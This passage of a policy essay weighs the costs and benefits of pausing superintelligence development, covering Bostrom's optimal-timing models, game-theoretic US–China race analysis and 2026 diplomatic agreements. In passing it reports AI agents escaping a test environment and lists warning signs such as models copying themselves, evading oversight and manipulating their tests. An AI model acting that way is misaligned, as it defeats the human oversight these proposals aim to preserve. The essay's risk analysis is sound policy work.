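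Methods would probably also improve more slowly during a pause. Researchers need large amounts of computing power to test their ideas, and Carlsmith expects progress to slow if they have less of it. Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that AI labour has roughly doubled the speed of research at Anthropic without running into a shortage of chips, which counts against the strongest version of this view. But Davidson still thinks that a shortage could slow research later, and that some methods may be discoverable only in larger training runs. A cap would keep researchers from finding those methods.

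The best reply is to lift the limit gradually. In the example, governments could allow one doubling at a time and require tests before the next. Developers would then take the same five steps as before, but with more time on each. This works only if the agreement holds while the limit is being lifted. If it collapsed, developers could use all the accumulated chips and methods at once. For this reason, Plan A calls for destroying data centres if the agreement collapses, and MIRI would restrict research on better methods from the start.

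Better methods also limit how long a pause stays useful. At the rate of improvement Carlsmith cites, someone with a tenth of the computing power of a leader who had stopped would catch up in a little over two years, and someone with a hundredth in about four and a half. The rate would probably fall during a pause, but automated research could raise it again. Carlsmith thinks limits on computing power could still remain effective for at least a few years, which is also when safety research should achieve the most.

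Pacing creates a smaller overhang than a halt, because companies keep putting new chips and methods to use. Some overhang would remain, however. Under IFP's proposal, a company might move thousands of chips from research to serving customers, and many of them could return to training at short notice. Carlsmith worries that built-up progress could harm a civilisation that has had no time to adapt to it. A slowdown that keeps existing models in wide use would leave people better prepared than one that withdraws them, because the public would keep getting used to AI.

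## Whether the benefits lost by waiting outweigh the risk avoided

A slowdown that makes advanced AI safer also delays whatever good that AI would do. If the AI would cure diseases that kill people now, some patients it would have saved will die during the delay. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how large the benefits are, how quickly the risk falls and whose interests count.

### What proponents expect to gain

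Amodei wants to slow down, but he believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) goes further and expects an aligned superintelligence to cure all diseases and reverse ageing. He also thinks it could make other catastrophes less likely, for example by helping countries avoid wars and counter new bioweapons.

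Of AI's possible benefits, cures have the most direct evidence, but that evidence is still thin. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* reports that by October 2026 no drug discovered or designed with AI had full approval from the US regulator. The closest candidate, zasocitinib, should get a decision in early 2027, but people dispute whether it counts, since its discoverers used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning. Some earlier candidates failed in trials. About 70% of all drugs pass the first phase of human testing, 33% the second and 25–30% the third, so only about 6% pass all three. AI may improve those odds, but researchers still have to test each drug on patients, and the last phase alone takes one to four years. Even so, delaying AI by a year could push every later cure back by a year, so there is still a case for speed.

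Forecasts of very rapid growth, such as Plan A's 50% or more a year, come from models rather than experience. Even if they are right, extra income is a weak reason to risk extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much extinction risk a planner would accept for faster growth. If extra consumption loses its value quickly as people get richer, the planner accepts very little risk, however fast the growth. The case against waiting depends mostly on medicine, because longer lives are a stronger reason to accept risk. Bostrom cites a 2024 paper by the economist Charles Jones, in which the tolerable risk rises greatly once AI also reduces mortality.

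Nobody can yet test whether superintelligence would protect humanity from other catastrophes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that an aligned superintelligence would probably help humanity survive the arrival of dangerous technologies such as advanced synthetic biology. It also points out that governments could slow those technologies and speed up protective ones, which would let them delay superintelligence without adding to the danger.

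### Surgery or Russian roulette

Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient could die during it, but will die before long without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone else will eventually die too unless something changes.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about another 1,400 years. Suppose a launch kills everyone with probability *x*. It still raises life expectancy if

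(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

This result depends almost entirely on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The model also leaves out the option of launching later at a lower risk, which is what most supporters of limits want.

### When another year of waiting is worthwhile

Let *p*(*t*) be the chance that launching at time *t* kills everyone, and let *m* be the yearly death rate until then. Someone alive today benefits only if they survive the wait and the launch then succeeds. The chance of both is

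*V*(*t*) = *e*^(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*(*t*))

To find the best time, differentiate:

*V*′(*t*) = *e*^(−*mt*) × [−*p*′(*t*) − *m*(1 − *p*(*t*))]

Waiting improves a person's chances while this is positive, that is, while

−*p*′(*t*) > *m*(1 − *p*(*t*))

Waiting is worthwhile if the risk of catastrophe, *p*, is falling faster than *m*(1 − *p*), the expected loss from waiting. Each year a share *m* of people die, and each of them loses a 1 − *p* chance of a much longer life. Carlsmith uses a death rate of 0.75% a year, or about 60 million deaths among 8 billion people. At that rate, if the risk of catastrophe is 20%, waiting is worthwhile if the risk falls by more than 0.75% × 0.8 = 0.6 percentage points a year.

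If the risk falls by the same proportion every year, so that *p*(*t*) = *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*), the best delay is

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m* + *r*)/*m*]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year. The first year of waiting lowers it by 4 percentage points, far more than the 0.6 points lost because some people die that year. The best delay would be about eight years, which would cut the risk to about 3%. Around 6% of today's population would die during the wait, but the average person's chance of reaching the good outcome would rise from 80% to 91%.

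Now suppose the risk falls by only 2% each year. The first year of waiting lowers it by 0.4 points, from 20% to 19.6%, so launching at once is best. A ten-year wait would reduce the risk to about 16%, but so many people would die in the meantime that the average person's chance of living through the launch would fall from 80% to 78%.

Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) estimates a more immediate loss, the AI services that customers go without when a company moves its chips to safety research. In a scenario that uses the AI Futures Project's guesses about risk, one such policy cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is less productive than expected. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two.

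### What Bostrom's fuller models recommend

The simple rule gives no credit for life during the wait. Someone who lives eight more good years and then dies in a failed launch counts the same as someone who dies today. Bostrom's timing model corrects this by maximising expected years of life. With a yearly death rate of *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after a successful one, the best delay becomes

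*t** = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

He sets *m*₀ at 2.5%, for 40 remaining years, and *m*₁ at 0.07%, for 1,400. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays, among others:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
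| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate rate. If the risk falls very fast, a short delay provides most of the possible safety gain, and if it hardly falls, people die during a long wait that barely reduces it.

The best delay depends heavily on the assumed death rate. In the case where a 20% risk falls by a fifth each year, using Bostrom's 2.5% instead of 0.75% in the simple rule would shorten the best delay from eight years to three. Carlsmith thinks 2.5% is too high. A constant rate of 2.5% would give people 40 more years on average, but the current rate is much lower because much of the world's population is young. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to less than 0.8% a year. Carlsmith's 0.75% is the better guide for delays of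 a few years, though the rate among people now alive would rise as they aged.

The size of the benefit matters even more. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait under Bostrom's formula is eight months if superintelligence would give people 1,400 years of life. If it would add only 20 years to their lives, the best wait is almost eleven years. Anyone who doubts that AI will soon reverse ageing should therefore favour waiting much longer than his main results suggest.

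When Bostrom discounts future years by 3% a year, the best delay lengthens from eight months to 2.6 years, because the distant centuries count for less. If life after the launch were also twice as good, launching at once would be best again. Allowing for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives brings back a delay of about a year.

Bostrom's more elaborate models separate the time it takes to build a system that is ready to launch from any deliberate pause before launching it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after such a system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it in their work. He assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. For many starting assumptions, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. In some scenarios, it is also worth speeding up development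 beforehand to reach the period of fast safety research sooner.

This advice supports a pause, but a later and shorter one than most supporters of limits want. It also assumes that researchers can contain a dangerous system while they study it. OpenAI's agents left their test environment in July 2026, though they were far from superintelligent. If a much more capable system could do the same, the stage at which this advice calls for a pause might be the most dangerous one, and the time to slow down would be before reaching it.

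Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It covers only people now alive, and it treats the launch date as something one decision-maker could set. He also lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. For example, a temporary measure might gradually become permanent.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

An average over the whole population hides large differences between people. Under the simple rule, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, someone with a 10% chance of dying this year should want to wait only if the risk is falling by more than 8 percentage points a year. For a healthy 20-year-old, whose chance of dying is about 0.07%, a fall of 0.06 points a year is enough. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best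 delay.

But a failed launch would also kill the young and healthy, who had less reason to hurry. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could stand for the expected share of people who die, rather than the chance that everybody does. On that reading, a launch certain to kill nine people in ten would pass his first test, because a tenth of 1,400 years is 140, which is more than 40. He doesn't recommend such a launch, but the example shows why a gain in average life expectancy alone can't justify a policy.

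In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about informed consent. He would require at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree. He also suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. That is a guess, not a survey result, but Bostrom's model can't be used to test it, because it measures how long and how well people live and leaves out most other things they care about. Replying to a similar criticism in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares his analysis to working out the trade-offs for a patient who still makes the final decision.

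### Giving weight to future people

If humanity dies out, no future generations will be born. Bostrom's earlier work emphasized this loss, and in 2003 he showed that even very long delays could in theory be worthwhile if they made humanity's survival more likely. His new paper deliberately leaves this loss out. One critic in the same discussion argues that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. A defender answers that most people do put the living first, and cites a survey in which participants did not see extinction as uniquely bad. Bostrom says he would not, all things considered, endorse a view that leaves out future generations, but he thinks it could be one part of a better view.

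Carlsmith calls ignoring future people in this context "a morally glaring omission" and applies the same reasoning to civilisation as a whole. He puts the background risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other causes besides AI at about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. Even if safe superintelligence would remove that risk entirely, and the risk from AI is 20%, the background risk during each year of waiting would reduce humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe by only 0.08 percentage points (0.1% × 0.8).

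The table applies the simple rule to both earlier cases. The middle row gives equal weight to the survival of people alive today and the survival of humanity.

| Whose survival counts | Yearly fall in risk that justifies waiting | Best delay if risk falls by a fifth a year | Best delay if risk falls by 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 0.60 points | About 8 years | None |
| Both equally | 0.34 points | About 11 years | About 8 years |
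| Humanity in the long run | 0.08 points | About 17 years | About 70 years |

When safety research is slow, whether to wait depends on how much weight future people get. Someone who cares only about people alive today should launch the AI at once, while someone who gives future people even 40% of the weight should wait. When safety research is fast, both should wait for years.

Carlsmith concludes that, with ideal coordination, at least a few years of delay would probably be worth it, and perhaps many more. To justify the delay, the risk from AI would have to fall by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, depending on how much weight future people get. Carlsmith thinks this is quite easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. His conclusion is reasonable for anyone who starts with a risk as high as 20%, but much less secure for someone who starts at 1%, because the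 risk then has little room to fall. Binder reached a less cautious result from a similar model in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors should accept even greater risks, which is a reason not to let them choose the launch date.

The formula's 70-year delay would make a poor plan, because few agreements last that long and the background risk might not stay at 0.1%. If safety research is fast, the best delay for humanity in the long run is 17 years, but it would fall to about seven if AI made pathogens much easier to design and raised the background risk to 1% a year. Carlsmith's biggest doubt about delay is that the world might become more dangerous in this way. The same arithmetic is also a reason not to demand near-certainty before lifting a limit. In the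 17-year case, the best moment to launch comes when the remaining risk is about 0.4%, and waiting beyond that for a formal proof of safety could endanger humanity more than launching.

### Disempowerment that kills nobody

Bostrom counts only deaths as a catastrophe. He notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, and that on his assumptions even a 100% chance of misalignment could plausibly be acceptable. A world in which AI systems kept people healthy for centuries but gave them no say over their future would therefore count as a success.

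To include the loss of control, let *d*(*t*) be the chance that a launch permanently disempowers people without killing them, and let *w* be how bad that would be, from 0 for no loss to 1 for a loss as great as death. The risk in the simple rule then becomes

*p*(*t*) + *w* × *d*(*t*)

Suppose a launch today has a 5% chance of killing everyone and a 15% chance of disempowering everyone, and that both chances fall by a fifth each year. If disempowerment doesn't matter, the best delay is about two years. If it is half as bad as death, the best delay is about six years, and if it is equally bad, about eight.

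Barnett, who thinks peaceful disempowerment could be good, would presumably choose a *w* near zero for it. Someone who thinks much of the future's value depends on self-government would choose a much higher one, especially if every later generation would lose self-government too. However, *d* may not fall during a delay, because human influence could continue to erode gradually.

### Benefits from safer AI in the meantime

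All these calculations assume that the benefits arrive only with superintelligence. Aguirre (2025) rejects that assumption in *Keep the Future Human*. He wants to avoid systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Instead, he would build "tool AI", which lacks at least one of these properties and which people can reliably control. One example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and took about a hundred-thousandth as much computing power to train as GPT-4. Several such tools could also work together under human supervision.

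On this view, medicine needs better instruments for human researchers more than it needs a data centre full of digital geniuses. People who gave up superintelligence for now "may lose surprisingly little". Aguirre cites the economist Michael Webb, who thought that, with further refinement, models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of incredible growth. The plan would also leave developers plenty of room, since its cap on computing power would start at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the level at which MIRI's draft would ban training runs.

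The more lives tool AI saved, the less people would lose by waiting for superintelligence. If it halved the yearly death rate to about 0.375%, the best delay for people now alive would rise from eight years to eleven if safety research is fast, and from nothing to about twelve years if it is slow. Bostrom accepts the principle, and suggests that if people became confident of a 90% cut in age-related decline within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years for superintelligence. But he doubts that AI short of superintelligence will reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach patients around the world. The record of AI-designed drugs so far supports his doubt.

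Carlsmith also expects tool AI to involve harder trade-offs than Aguirre hopes. An assistant that can plan a research programme is more useful than one that answers a single question, but also closer to the kind of system Aguirre wants to avoid. Aguirre acknowledges that improving any one of a system's autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to improve the other two, and that slower cures would be "a real cost".

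Aguirre also argues that if people wait until superintelligence is safe, almost everyone will still enjoy the rewards. This is nearly true for a three-year delay, during which about 2% of the people now alive would die, but more than half of them would die during a fifty-year delay.

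## Whether rival states and companies would join an agreement

No single body decides when to build superintelligence, so a delay of a few years might never happen even if it would be good for humanity as a whole. Several companies and at least two governments would have to hold back, each knowing that the others might not. Whether they would do so depends largely on how dangerous they think a race is.

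### Two games that look alike

People often describe the AI race as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, even though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Carlsmith thinks this comparison can make cooperation look harder than it is, because the race may be closer to a *stag hunt*. In that game, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each hunter will go after the stag if they expect the other to help, and a hare otherwise.

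Carlsmith's example has two rival countries. If yours builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50%. If the rival builds it first, the chance is 60%, since you trust your own safety work more than theirs. If both hold back, the eventual risk is 10%. To compare the outcomes, suppose you value a surviving world led by your country at 1, one led by the rival at 0.4, a shared one at 0.7, and extinction at 0. These values are only illustrative. Multiplying each by the chance of survival gives your payoffs:

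| | They hold back | They race |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| **You race** | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.33 |

The bottom right figure assumes that each country has an even chance of winning.

If the rival races, you should race too, because 0.33 is better than 0.16. But if the rival holds back, you do best by holding back as well, even without a treaty or any threat of punishment, because winning isn't worth the extra 40 points of extinction risk. Let *q* be your confidence that the rival will hold back. Restraint pays if

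0.63*q* + 0.16(1 − *q*) > 0.50*q* + 0.33(1 − *q*)

which holds when *q* is above 0.17 ÷ 0.30, or about 57%.

You therefore need to be fairly confident, but not certain, that the rival will cooperate. Expectations can also be self-fulfilling. If American officials assume China will race, racing becomes their best choice, and Chinese officials who see them racing have strong reason to do the same. Carlsmith concludes that it matters how credibly each side signals its willingness to cooperate.

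How confident a country needs to be also depends on whether it is ahead. A country with an 80% chance of winning a race should hold back only if it is at least 68% confident that its rival will too. A country with a 20% chance needs to be only 34% confident, because it has less to lose by not racing. On these numbers, China, which is behind, should be easier to persuade than the United States.

Carlsmith also describes a more hopeful case, in which a second racer makes catastrophe more likely because either project could go wrong. If a race between two countries carried an 80% risk of extinction, joining it would be worth 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, slightly less than the 0.16 from standing aside. Each country would then stay out of the race, whatever it expected the other to do.

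### How beliefs about danger change the game

Now suppose a government thinks any race carries a 5% risk of extinction, and that mutual restraint would lower that risk to 1%. Everything else stays the same.

| | They hold back | They race |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 0.99 × 0.7 ≈ 0.69 | 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38 |
| **You race** | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.38 ≈ 0.67 |

The game is now a true prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by racing even if it is sure its rival will hold back. Both would still slightly prefer mutual restraint to a race, but a country that put its chance of winning above about 55% would prefer the race. In the first game, even a country certain to win would get 0.63 from an agreement and only 0.50 from racing.

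A government that believed AI had a 5% chance of causing human extinction could still rationally choose to race to build it, even though that risk is enormous by any normal standard of public safety. Stronger evidence of the danger may therefore help negotiators more than improvements to the treaty.

The two governments may also disagree about whether the danger is real. Carlsmith points out that an actor who thinks it isn't may race whatever others do, and may not want an agreement even if everyone else would keep it. A government that fears losing control of AI therefore has a reason to share its evidence with its rival, since a rival with the same fear is easier to make a deal with.

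### What the two governments say about the danger

President Trump talks as if the second game were the real one, or as if there were no danger. On 14 September 2026, ten days before he was due to meet President Xi Jinping in Washington, he wrote that the only guardrail the United States needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" The same day, China's foreign ministry dismissed the appeals to pace AI development, saying that such talk would "only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*).

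The two refusals had different grounds. In China, the appeals looked like another American attempt to contain the country. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Forlini that Xi sees AI as a rare chance to change the balance of technological power, and that China "does not need U.S. permission" to speed up or slow down. Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, called Amodei's September essay self-serving and thought its timing was convenient, since Chinese models were catching up.

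According to Asia Times (2026), some Chinese commentators suspected that the Trump administration wanted the AI talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Anyone who believes this will see an American offer of restraint as a sign of weakness.

But Chinese leaders do speak about losing control of AI. When Xi met Trump again in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) contrasts Xi's measured tone with Trump's repeated dismissals of the idea that AI could threaten humanity. Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA told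 Forlini that Xi wants a serious dialogue on the safety of frontier models, but that any agreement is "a long way" off because the two countries have no shared view of how to test models or what role governments should play.

China has also set out terms for its wider relationship with the United States. After the Washington summit, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that fairness between the two countries means rejecting zero-sum games and not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). A tie, as in Plan A, could meet that condition more easily than a plan that keeps democracies ahead.

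Public statements are weak evidence of what leaders believe, and the documents the two countries have signed are more informative. A government that wants a say in global rules has good reason to talk about human control even if it doesn't fear losing that control, while a government that is ahead in AI has good reason to play down the danger.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation in Beijing in May 2026, and their officials prepared for talks in September, the first dialogue on AI between the two countries under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the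 results. The seventh item has two parts:

1. A China–US AI Dialogue, in which officials exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November.
2. A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

The eighth item is about two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House calls its talks with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The name makes them sound more ambitious than they are, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all kinds of AI.

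The communication channel is the hotline that Amodei welcomed. Treasury Secretary Bessent wants either government to be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its models. But public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). So it is unclear whether the United States would have to tell China about a case like the Hugging Face breach.

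In November, Bessent expected the dialogue to include sharing methods of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting that month, he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. The Chinese account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

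None of this limits what either country may build. The military understanding covers how armed forces use AI, so a government could comply fully while racing to build superintelligence. The two countries also kept competing during the summit. That week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent thinks the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American labs to stay ahead.

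Even so, regular contact has some value in a stag hunt, where each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Officials who talk regularly are less likely to mistake an accident for an attack, and an honest report of a frightening incident could change what the other government believes about the danger. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability more durable, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

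Relations between the United States and China are still fragile. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the truce in their trade war runs only until 10 January 2027. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Chen, who was in Shenzhen, thought both governments might prefer to start with easier subjects such as farm trade, which could build some trust before they turned to AI and chips.

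### Promises by companies and other governments

On 29 September, four days after Xi left Washington, Trump and leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. It had no firm timetable until 3 December, when the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

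A company that missed these deadlines would break a promise to the president but not a law. The Accord also doesn't require anyone to slow down, though it could make a slowdown easier. A company that will slow down only if its rivals do needs to know what those rivals are doing, and auditors could provide that information if they have enough access and are allowed to share what they find.

The *Paris Call for AI Safety and Security* came out on 9 November. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.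 Without the United States and China, the signatory governments have little direct authority over the most important AI companies.

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Guterres can't impose a framework, and Trump had already rejected the idea, telling the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI.

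| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they are supposed to do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | The two governments | Exchange views and keep a line open for warnings | Any public rule on which incidents to report |
| US–China understanding on military AI | The two governments | Keep humans involved in major military decisions | An explanation of how it would work |
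| White House Accord | Companies including the six above | Form safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026 | Legal force |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Allow outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts | Deadlines, common risk limits, the United States and China |
| UN Secretary-General's call | Addressed to all countries | Develop a framework within a year | An agreed text and American support |

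By early December 2026, no government or company had promised another to develop AI more slowly. Nuclear diplomacy also began modestly. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and within two months they agreed to ban most nuclear tests. But they did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. If forecasts that AI research will be automated within a few years are even roughly right, taking nine years to agree on limits for AI would be far too slow.

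### How older agreements fared

Earlier agreements on dangerous technologies had very different terms, which explain a good deal about what became of them.

| Agreement | Main terms | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (in force from 1975) | Bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons; has no inspectors | The Soviet Union signed and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history |
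| Montreal Protocol (signed in 1987) | Phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer; restricts trade with non-members; pays poorer members to comply | Every UN member joined, and production of the chemicals fell by about 99% |
| New START (in force from 2011) | Capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, with up to 18 inspections a year | Inspections stopped in 2020; Russia suspended the treaty in 2023; it expired in 2026 |

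The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest of the three to a bare prohibition. Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet programme before moving to the United States, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. They were wrong, but the treaty gave them no way to find out. This is how a stag hunt fails, since each side might have preferred mutual restraint but one trusted the other too little to practise it.

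For New START's first nine years, inspectors could check which nuclear weapons the United States and Russia had deployed. The treaty then broke down for reasons that had little to do with those weapons. The pandemic interrupted inspections, and Russia later suspended its participation during its war in Ukraine, citing Western support for Ukraine. A US–China agreement on AI could similarly fail because of a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs, even if both countries had fully complied.

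International inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the 2015 nuclear deal's limits on enriched uranium, but Trump withdrew the United States in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year, and the two countries later went to war. The Senate had never ratified the deal, which made it easier for a new president to abandon. Chinese negotiators would probably notice that one president's promise to limit the pace of AI development would have the same weakness.

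The Montreal Protocol is the clear success, mainly because its terms changed what countries stood to gain. Countries that stayed out could not trade ozone-depleting chemicals with members, and poor countries that joined got money for the transition. It also helped that DuPont, the world's largest producer of the chemicals, began supporting international limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell substitutes. The protocol did not stop all cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again within a few years.

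Tool AI is the nearest substitute for AI that could disempower humanity, but it is not as good. If Aguirre is right that people would lose little by settling for tool AI, an agreement on AI could resemble the Montreal Protocol. Otherwise, states and companies that signed would be giving up something that no other product can replace.

The list of treaties also leaves out technologies that countries gave up on their own. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, according to research on technological restraint, and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped plans for radiological "death dust" weapons, even though an attempt to ban these by treaty failed. The physicist Edward Teller's design for a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, was never built. People probably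 underestimate how common such decisions are, because few remember weapons that were never built.

These cases count against the view of Mechanize's founders that people can do little to steer technology, but they are less encouraging about AI. Governments dropped some of these projects because they were expensive, unworkable or no better than existing weapons, so those decisions are weak evidence of whether governments would give up something valuable. Restraint was also easier when a project needed many years of spending before it produced anything useful, or when a single institution controlled it. AI companies, however, compete with one another and can sell a profitable product at almost every stage of development.

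### Using pressure to get a deal

Salib and Goldstein doubt that China would ever accept second place. They propose that the United States give up its threat to throttle Chinese AI development if both countries agree to pace their AI development. Export controls on chips are the obvious way to carry out that threat.

The payoffs help to show when this could work. Take the second game, with its 5% risk, and suppose throttling cut China's chance of winning from 50% to 20%. A race would then be worth

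0.95 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.49

to China, compared with 0.69 for mutual restraint. China would have a much stronger reason to sign than when a race was worth 0.67. But the American chance of winning would rise to 80%, which would make a race worth

0.95 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.84

to the United States, well above the 0.69 from a deal. The pressure that brought China to the table would give the United States a reason to leave it.

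This problem disappears if American leaders think a race is very dangerous. Under the risks in Carlsmith's example, a race is worth only 0.43 to the United States even with an 80% chance of winning, so it would still prefer an agreement worth 0.63. Salib and Goldstein's exchange therefore works only if the American government fears a race more than it values winning, and the Chinese government believes that it does. Trump's public remarks make both conditions hard to meet.

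Throttling also works only while China needs what the United States can withhold. According to AsiaOne, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, but Chinese companies have ordered few of them while they try to build their own supply. Bessent thinks Chinese companies are probably many years behind. If so, the threat has time to work, though it will weaken as China learns to make more of the chips it needs. The November restrictions were also not tied to any public offer on pacing. Penalties give China a reason to cooperate only if the United States is prepared to lift them in return.

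China can apply pressure of its own. According to ABC News, China responded to American tariffs in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, which cut supplies to the United States and other countries. An attempt to force China into a deal on AI could therefore start another trade war, which would occupy the officials needed to negotiate limits on AI.

### A pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, would rely less on pressure. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), she accepts that the two countries are unlikely to agree soon on surveillance, censorship or military uses of AI. But she argues that neither would benefit from a system that copied itself without permission, evaded oversight or helped someone cause a biological catastrophe, so an agreement could be limited to those dangers.

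Wagman would not negotiate a permanent speed limit. Instead, the two countries would agree in advance on warning signs, such as:

- AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research without people
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- unusual jumps in the use of computing power
- changes that leave people less able to see what autonomous systems are doing

Two rival countries could agree to slow or pause specified kinds of AI development if there were signs that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up. They would do so before anyone reached that capability. This is close to Carlsmith's idea of building the brakes, and a government that thinks the danger is remote could sign the agreement believing it would never have to slow down.

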